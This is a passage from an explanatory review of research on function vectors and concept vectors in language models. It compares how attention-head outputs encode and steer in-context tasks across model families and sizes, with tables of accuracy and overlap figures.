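| Antonym OE, antonym MC | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Plural OE, plural MC | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Antonym OE, plural OE | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym MC, plural MC | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Antonym OE, plural MC | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
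| Antonym MC, plural OE | 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| **Score $\rho$** | | **0.83** | **−0.21** |

Head A ranks both same-concept pairs at the top and scores 0.83, the highest possible here because the ties in $C$ keep $\rho$ below 1. Head B groups prompts by format, so it scores below zero. Head B could still have a large AIE if its output helps the model answer.

Scoring heads this way needs one run per prompt and no patching. But it is purely correlational, so Vig and colleagues' objection to probes applies here too, that a head can encode the concept without the model using it.

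A *concept vector* is the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs. Concept vectors grouped by concept across formats, partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for that property. Some trace of format remained, with a mean similarity of 0.55 within a format type.

The two methods choose mostly different heads, though in similar layers. The table shows how many heads the two lists share when each list has 5, 20, 50 or 100.

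| Heads in both lists | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The two lists differ most among their highest-ranked heads. They share 28 of their 100 heads, while two random lists of 100 would share about ten, since Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Heads with a moderate causal effect therefore encode the concept more consistently than the average head.

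### Steering with each kind of vector

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues built prompts with two tasks. Each prompt gives three examples of one concept, such as antonyms, then two English–French translations and a new English word. Without a vector, the models tend to keep translating. The researchers injected a vector for the earlier concept and measured how much this raised the probability of the answer that fits that concept.

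For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B without an added vector gives a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the largest gains in probability, in percentage points, after adding an antonym vector from each source.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
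| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The pieces "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet", so the French function vector makes the model give an antonym, but in French. The multiple-choice function vector mostly makes it open a bracket, and none of the five tokens that gain most is an antonym.

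The averages over 100 prompts per concept show the same pattern as the "salty" example. Function vectors from open-ended English prompts gave the largest gains, but those from other formats often did much worse, especially those from multiple choice. Concept vectors gave smaller gains that depended less on the source prompts. Opiełka and colleagues also injected vectors from different formats and compared the model's whole next-token distributions, which varied less across formats with concept vectors than with function vectors.

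In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the French translation almost as much as those from French prompts did. The competing task in these prompts is translation into French, so a general signal to answer in another language would produce French.

Concept vectors, however, had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, and seem to work only when the prompt already contains the concept. In a variant of the experiment with Spanish antonyms, concept vectors from English prompts raised the probability of the Spanish antonym, so the prompt supplied the language and the vector strengthened the task. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept vectors can only adjust a task that is already present, whereas function vectors can start one.

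### Reconciling the two sets of results

Both studies found that a vector from open-ended English prompts works well in other open-ended English prompts. Todd and colleagues always took their vectors from such prompts and varied the prompts they added them to, so they didn't test the cases that fail, where the vector comes from another language or question type. Their templates also differ from one another only in labels and spacing, a much smaller change than going from open-ended to multiple-choice questions.

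The strength of the injection may widen the gap. Todd and colleagues added their vectors at natural size. Opiełka and colleagues searched for the best settings and used vectors from one to five heads at 10 or 15 times natural size. Scaling up the vectors amplifies the format part along with the task part, and could turn a mild preference for a bracket into the model's main prediction.

Another possible reason the AIE finds format-bound heads is that researchers usually patch from clean prompts into corrupted prompts of the same format. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 70B by patching mean head outputs from one format into corrupted prompts in another.

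| Outputs from | Patched into | Highest AIE of any head | Function vector heads in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

Head 18 in layer 31 ranked in the top five in every row, and no concept vector head did in any row. This evidence is strong for open-ended destinations but weak for multiple-choice ones, where no patch had much effect and the ranking therefore means little.

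The rows that start from multiple choice are the most informative about what the vectors share. Patching in one head's average output on multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer in open-ended English prompts by 23 percentage points. That output must contain something useful for the open-ended task, which fits the idea that the vectors have a shared task part and a large format part. Patching also deletes the head's output on the corrupted prompt, which could account for some of the gain. A control that patched in the multiple-choice average for a different concept would separate the two effects.

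### Vectors from written instructions

A prompt can also state the task in words, with no examples at all. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the extraction method to such prompts:

1. They showed example pairs to a large model, Llama-3.1-405B, which worked out the task and wrote instructions for it, such as "Create an opposing term". For each task and each model they kept the five instructions that gave the highest accuracy.
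2. They computed the mean head outputs over 100 prompts, each with an instruction and a query.
3. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they replaced it with text of about the same length and probability that doesn't describe the task. They used random tokens, fragments of Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks, such as "Provide the plural version".
4. They scored the heads by patching these uninformative prompts, as in the original method, and summed the top 20.

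They ran this on about 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, mainly in four Llama models with three or eight billion parameters, and repeated the original extraction from examples for comparison. In the best models, instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Written instructions gave about 83–85% in the two instruction-tuned models, so the vectors recover a good part of the instructions' effect but not all of it. The vectors worked much better in the instruction-tuned models than in their base versions.

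Instructions and examples mostly led to different heads. The top 20 heads for each had seven in common in both 3B models and four in both 8B models. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but greater than chance. Across the four models, the top 20 heads for examples had an average causal effect 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as the top 20 for instructions, which suggests that the information from a written instruction is spread over more of the network.

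If the two vectors contain different information, injecting both should help more than injecting either alone. It did in all four models except the base 8B model. But Davidson and colleagues also found that adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well as adding both. Some of the benefit therefore comes from a stronger injection rather than from extra information.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using one kind of prompt to choose the heads and the other to compute their mean outputs. Every mixture did worse than the matching vectors, but the drop was usually smaller for instruction heads with outputs from example prompts than for example heads with outputs from instruction prompts. They infer that instructions draw on heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

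Their causal scores support this asymmetry less clearly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instruction heads have an average effect of 0.0037 on example prompts, while example heads have an average effect of 0.0019 on instruction prompts. But effects are generally larger on example prompts, where example heads average 0.0147, compared with 0.0067 for instruction heads on instruction prompts. Instruction heads therefore have 25% of the effect of example heads on example prompts, and example heads have 28% of the effect of instruction heads on instruction prompts. In the other three models, these shares are 16–23% and 33–50%, so the asymmetry is reversed on this relative scale.

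Davidson and colleagues respond to the concern about scale by pointing out that the median head in the whole model has a larger effect on instruction prompts. But the median effect is about 0.00001 or less, so it is weak evidence about the few heads that matter. The accuracy of the mixed vectors is better evidence for their claim.

Both kinds of vector also worked less well outside their own setting. Vectors from examples did worse on zero-shot prompts than on shuffled-label prompts, and vectors from instructions worked poorly on shuffled-label prompts. Davidson and colleagues say only that they found no common representation with this method, so another method could still find one.

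### Heads whose output names the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Todd and his co-author David Bau, report such a common representation in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They decoded each head's output into the vocabulary and looked for words that describe the task, instead of ranking heads by causal effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the output of head 25 in layer 16 decodes to "cities" when the task is to name a capital and to "companies" when it is to name a product's maker.

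A head counts as a *lexical task head* if, in at least 10% of the prompts of one style (instructions or examples), at least one of its ten highest tokens is on a list of words for the task. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for both styles. Davidson and colleagues found only four of 20 heads shared in the same model. Copying a word such as "city" from the instruction can't fully explain the overlap, because the example prompts don't contain that word. The 10% threshold is loose, though, which makes it easier for a head to qualify in both styles.

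To test whether the heads matter, Yang and colleagues patched their average outputs into zero-shot prompts and scaled them up. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not help with capitals. Lexical task heads can therefore trigger a task in a zero-shot prompt, which concept vectors could not do, though they recovered between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task.

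The same heads may explain why wording matters. On antonyms, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied by a factor of four between prompts for the same words. Successful prompts activated more lexical task heads than failed ones did, and activated them more strongly. Replacing the weak outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts corrected some failures. If this explanation is right, different prompts for a task can produce the same signal at different strengths. Cosine similarity would miss this difference because it ignores vector length.

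## How consistent the findings are across model families and sizes

Most of the detailed results about function vectors come from GPT-J, which EleutherAI released in 2021. Todd and colleagues also extracted vectors from EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and from the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Other researchers have since applied the method to Pythia, GPT-2, Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The method finds influential heads in all of these models, but the vectors built from those heads work better in some models than in others.

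### The five original models

For each model, Todd and colleagues ranked the heads again and injected the vectors about a third of the way through the network, at layer 9 in GPT-J, layer 15 in GPT-NeoX, and layers 11, 14 and 26 in the three Llama 2 models. The accuracy figures below are averages over the six main tasks. A dash marks a result that Todd and colleagues show only in a chart.

| Model | Heads | Heads selected | Highest AIE | Layers with the strongest heads | Zero-shot accuracy, without and with the vector |
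|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 10 (2.2%) | 0.053 | Early-middle | 5.5% → 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1,024 | 20 (2.0%) | 0.047 | Middle | – |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1,600 | 50 (3.1%) | – | Middle | – |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 (1.8%) | – | 10 to 20, of 44 | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5,120 | 100 (2.0%) | 0.037 | Middle | 8.2% → 83.8% |

In the three models with exact figures, the function vector makes zero-shot accuracy 8 to 11 times higher. It also raises accuracy on shuffled-label prompts, from 32.5% to 90.7% in GPT-NeoX and from 52.3% to 96.5% in the largest Llama 2.

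Size alone doesn't explain the differences. GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-J, but its vectors are no better. The vectors from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 are much better, but Meta trained that model on about two trillion tokens, over four times as many as either EleutherAI model. Todd and colleagues also used twice as many heads for it as for GPT-NeoX. Results from three models aren't enough to tell how much size, training data and the number of heads each contributed.

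The largest model also did better than GPT-J on the 34 tasks beyond the six main ones, with a zero-shot accuracy of 74.2% with the vector, compared with 46.1% in GPT-J. These figures cover only queries that a model gets right when given examples, so a more capable model is probably tested on harder queries. If so, the figures understate the larger model's lead.

### Head strength, head location and the late drop

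Todd and colleagues observe that the highest AIE drops slightly as models get larger, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-J and the smallest Llama 2 are almost the same size, so the difference between their highest AIEs (0.053 and 0.047) probably reflects something else, such as the model family or the number of heads. That leaves one comparison within a family, between the smallest and largest Llama 2. Even there, the tasks can differ, because Todd and colleagues score each model only on tasks it can do.

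A model with a lower maximum can still have a strong vector. The largest Llama 2 model has the lowest maximum in the table but the highest accuracy, because its vector sums the outputs of 100 heads.

GPT-NeoX's strongest heads are in layers 10 to 20, which Todd and colleagues describe as earlier than in the other models. These layers are 23% to 45% of the way through the network. Two of the three GPT-J heads that they name, 8-1 and 12-10, are within that range, at 29% and 43%. GPT-NeoX therefore seems to differ more from Llama 2 than from GPT-J.

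Accuracy drops when the function vector is injected too late in the model. The drop comes around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and after layer 48 of 80 in the largest Llama 2, where it is sharpest. In GPT-J it comes about two thirds of the way through the layers.

More layers remain after the drop in deeper networks, with about nine in GPT-J, 15 to 20 in the middle-sized Llama 2, and 32 in the largest. Deeper models therefore seem to spread the process of turning the vector into an answer over more layers, rather than using a fixed number. The best layer may behave differently, since Hendel and colleagues found that it hardly moved between LLaMA models of three sizes.

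### Gains with size differ between tasks

Todd and colleagues' clearest comparison of single tasks comes from a harder set, in which the model must transform the last item of a list. For example, in the capital-city version, the correct answer for "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" is "Paris". They tested three models and counted every query, including those the model gets wrong when given examples. Each cell gives accuracy with ten examples, then zero-shot accuracy with the vector.

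| Task, applied to the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 (13B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise | 91% / 64% | 94% / 63% | 99% / 93% |
| Capitalise first letter | 75% / 76% | 85% / 89% | 67% / 60% |
| Plural | 90% / 28% | 89% / 43% | 98% / 69% |
| Past tense | 89% / 18% | 96% / 22% | 98% / 93% |
| Capital city | 32% / 15% | 86% / 73% | 81% / 91% |
| Product's maker | 35% / 30% | 47% / 44% | 49% / 34% |
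| Antonym | 25% / 2% | 53% / 26% | 67% / 43% |
| English–French | 45% / 16% | 75% / 32% | 84% / 13% |
| **Average** | **60% / 31%** | **78% / 49%** | **80% / 62%** |

On average, the vector reproduces 52% of the few-shot accuracy in GPT-J, 63% in the middle model and 77% in the largest, but the improvement varies by task. The figure for past tenses rises from 18% to 22% to 93%, while the vector for naming a product's maker does about as well in GPT-J as in the largest Llama 2.

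The function vector for French translation works less well in the largest model. Given examples, this model translates far better than GPT-J, but with the vector it gives the right word only 13% of the time. Todd and colleagues also report low accuracy on ordinary English–French prompts in GPT-NeoX and the largest Llama 2, although the vector greatly improves on the zero-shot baseline in both.

One possible cause is that the vector in large models carries a signal to translate but doesn't specify the language well enough. Consistent with this, Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors from Spanish prompts also promoted French words in the larger models they studied. Counting how often the largest Llama 2 model answers in German or Spanish would test this.

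### Adding and subtracting vectors

Todd and colleagues also used these list tasks to ask whether a vector has separate parts for choosing an item and for transforming it. They extracted vectors for three tasks: copying the first item, copying the last item, and giving the capital of the first item. They then combined them to make a vector for the fourth:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

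The subtraction should cancel "first" and "copy" and leave "last" and "capital". Todd and colleagues built a vector this way for each of the eight tasks in the table and compared it with one extracted directly from examples of the full task.

In GPT-J, the combined vectors did better than the extracted ones on seven of the eight tasks, averaging 43% compared with 31%. On capital cities, the combined vector reached 60%, also well above GPT-J's 32% with ten examples. This might be because GPT-J names the capital of a list's first country more accurately, so the combined vector starts from better prompts.

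In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the combined vectors averaged 45%, slightly below the 49% for extracted ones, and on capital cities they reached only 37%, compared with 73%. In the largest Llama 2 model, the combined vectors matched or slightly beat the extracted ones on every task, averaging 65% compared with 62%. Combining vectors works to some extent in all three models, but it has a large advantage over direct extraction only in GPT-J.

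### Smaller models: Pythia and GPT-2

Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* extends the comparison to models as small as 70 million parameters. The top 2% of heads, which the study treats as function vector heads, amount to about one head in the smallest Pythia model and 24 in the largest GPT-2. They were generally slightly deeper than the induction heads, which are in early-middle layers. Function vector heads are therefore in roughly the same place even in models about a thousandth the size of the largest Llama 2.

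Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in head scores with model size, so their results don't support the idea that heads weaken as models grow. The scores were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, and very low in both the smallest Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Todd and colleagues saw a decline from GPT-J through two Llama 2 models, so low scores in Llama 2 would explain the decline without any effect of size.

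Yin and Steinhardt suggest that wide heads may be stronger. The short vector inside each head has 256 entries in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and 128 in the 1.4-billion one, compared with 64 to 80 in most other models of similar size. But Llama 2 scores low despite also having 128 entries, which they think may be due to other architectural differences.

Yin and Steinhardt also tested the vectors on 40 tasks by adding them to shuffled-label prompts a third of the way through the network. In most models, this recovered most of the model's accuracy with correct examples. The exception was the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, although the method worked in larger and smaller Pythia models. They again suggest that narrow heads, with 80 entries each, are the reason, but the method worked in the largest GPT-2, whose heads have only 64. Shuffled-label prompts are also the easier test.

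Induction heads appear before function vector heads in all seven Pythia models. Induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appear at around step 16,000 and keep getting stronger until training ends. Few-shot accuracy starts to rise with the induction heads, long before the function vector heads appear, so something other than function vector heads must cause the first gains. These timings are approximate because Yin and Steinhardt looked at only eight points in training.

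### Newer models: Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

The six models in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* are more recent. The table shows how many heads the experimenters selected in each, and which layers and strengths they tried in looking for the best result. A strength of 1 leaves the vector at its natural size.

| Model | Heads | Heads selected | Strengths tried | Layers tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
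| Gemma-2 2B | 208 | 20 (9.6%) | 1 to 25 | 0 to 9, of 26 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 672 | 20 (3.0%) | 1 to 30 | 0 to 13, of 42 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 1,472 | 70 (4.8%) | 1 to 30 | 0 to 15, of 46 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 512 | 20 (3.9%) | 1 to 4 | 0 to 5, of 16 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 672 | 50 (7.4%) | 0.5 to 4 | 0 to 19, of 28 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 1,024 | 50 (4.9%) | 1 to 24 | 0 to 22, of 32 |

Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.2 3B have the same number of heads, but the experimenters selected 20 in one and 50 in the other. They say they chose the number empirically and that it increases with the number of heads in the model. The differences in the table could mean that some models spread a task over more heads, or only that the experimenters tuned the number separately for each model.

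The wide range of strengths suggests that adding vectors at their natural size doesn't test all models equally. A vector's effect depends on its size relative to the residual stream, and this ratio can differ between models. A test at natural size, like that of Todd and colleagues, could therefore fail in one model and succeed in another even if both vectors point in the right direction.

The searches in the last two Llama models go about two thirds of the way through the network, although the paper describes stopping at a third. The deeper stopping point is closer to where Todd and colleagues found the drop in GPT-J and Llama 2.

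Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 also have only a few influential heads, at both about 7 to 8 billion and 70 to 72 billion parameters, and their vectors all depend on the prompt format. To compare vectors, Opiełka and colleagues used the top five heads in Llama 3.1 70B, two in Qwen 2.5 72B, and one in each of the smaller models, where the "function vector" is therefore a single head's output. Todd and colleagues' vector for Llama 2 70B sums the outputs of 100 heads, so results for their vector may not apply to Opiełka and colleagues' vectors, or the reverse.

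Function vectors also persist after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They appear in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, shown in the table above, and in the instruction-tuned Llama models that Davidson and colleagues studied. Yanaka and Yamamoto obtained working vectors in Qwen3-4B, though only for some tasks.

### Comparing numbers from different studies

These studies follow the same general method but differ in almost every setting.

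| | Todd and colleagues | Yin and Steinhardt | *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* | Opiełka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the vector | About 2–3% | 2% | 3–10% | 1 to 5 heads when steering |
| Tasks used to score heads | Abstractive only | Abstractive and extractive | Five ordinary and five ambiguous | Seven concepts in three formats |
| Examples per prompt | 10 | 10 | 3, 5 or 10 | 3 or 5 |
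| Corruption | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels | Replaced inputs |
| Strength of injection | Natural | Natural | Best of a range | Best of a range |
| Layer of injection | One third of the way | One third of the way | Best of a range | Best of a range |
| Prompts for testing the vector | Zero-shot and shuffled-label | Shuffled-label | Zero-shot | Mostly two tasks in one prompt |

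In Llama 2 70B, the highest AIE of any head is 0.037. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues measured 0.41 when they patched outputs from French prompts into English ones. This difference doesn't show that heads became eleven times stronger between the two generations, because the corruption, the number of examples and the tasks also changed. Any of these could change how likely the right answer is before patching.

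Accuracy is also hard to compare across studies, because some report the best result from many layers and strengths while others fix both in advance. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies. Todd and colleagues used fixed settings, which makes their five models easier to compare, but they still changed the number of heads between models.

### Replicating the method and replicating a finding

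The extraction method has worked in many models, but researchers haven't repeated every finding as widely. The next table lists the models used to test each finding.

| Finding | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few heads have most of the measurable effect | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | Holds in all |
| Removing these heads hurts few-shot accuracy | Pythia, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7B) | Holds in all twelve |
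| The vector restores accuracy on shuffled-label prompts | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2, Pythia, GPT-2 | Holds in most, but not in Pythia 2.8B |
| The vector works on zero-shot prompts | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2, Gemma 2, Llama 3 | Holds, with wide differences between tasks |
| Combined vectors beat extracted ones | GPT-J, Llama 2 (13B and 70B) | Clear only in GPT-J |
| One vector works in 20 other templates | GPT-J | One model only |
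| The vector decodes to words of the right type | GPT-J | One model only |

Yin and Steinhardt got similar results from removing heads whether they replaced a head's output with its average, with zeros, or with the output of another head.

Todd and colleagues measured the last two rows in a single model from 2021, though these findings are often taken as general properties of function vectors. Nadaf got less readable results in newer models, but those vectors are not sums of head outputs, so they don't settle whether the findings are general.

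Two models can also give the same result in different ways. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva examined this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, using GPT-2, Pythia and the John-and-Mary sentences. They altered parts of each model that earlier research had found irrelevant to the task, to produce variants that should solve it in the same way. They then checked how often a model's internal representations were closer to its own variant's than to the other model's. Their score is 1 if this happens half the time, meaning the models can't be told apart, and 0 if it always happens.

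Within each family, the score averaged at least 0.73 across models ranging from under 100 million to almost three billion parameters. Between the families, it averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier research that found one mechanism for the task in GPT-2 and another in Pythia. Sun and Toneva didn't compare function vectors between models, but their result raises the possibility that later layers use the outputs of function vector heads differently in GPT-2 and Pythia, even though these heads matter in both.

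### Models that these studies leave out

The largest model in these comparisons has 72 billion parameters, and all the models are dense, meaning that each layer has a single MLP that processes every token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of a layer's many MLPs. A researcher could extract a vector from such a model in the same way, because its attention heads work as they do in a dense model. But the injected vector would become part of the router's input, so it could change which MLPs process the token as well as what they compute.

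Reasoning models raise a different problem because they can write many intermediate steps before they answer. The answer then doesn't immediately follow the last token of the prompt, so a vector added there might influence only the first step. A researcher would have to decide whether to add the vector once, at every generated token, or only when the answer begins.

Outside researchers can't run these tests on closed models, so only the developers could check whether their largest models contain function vectors. Extraction requires recording every head's output, and injection requires access to the residual stream while the model runs. Companies that sell access to a closed model normally return only its text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens.
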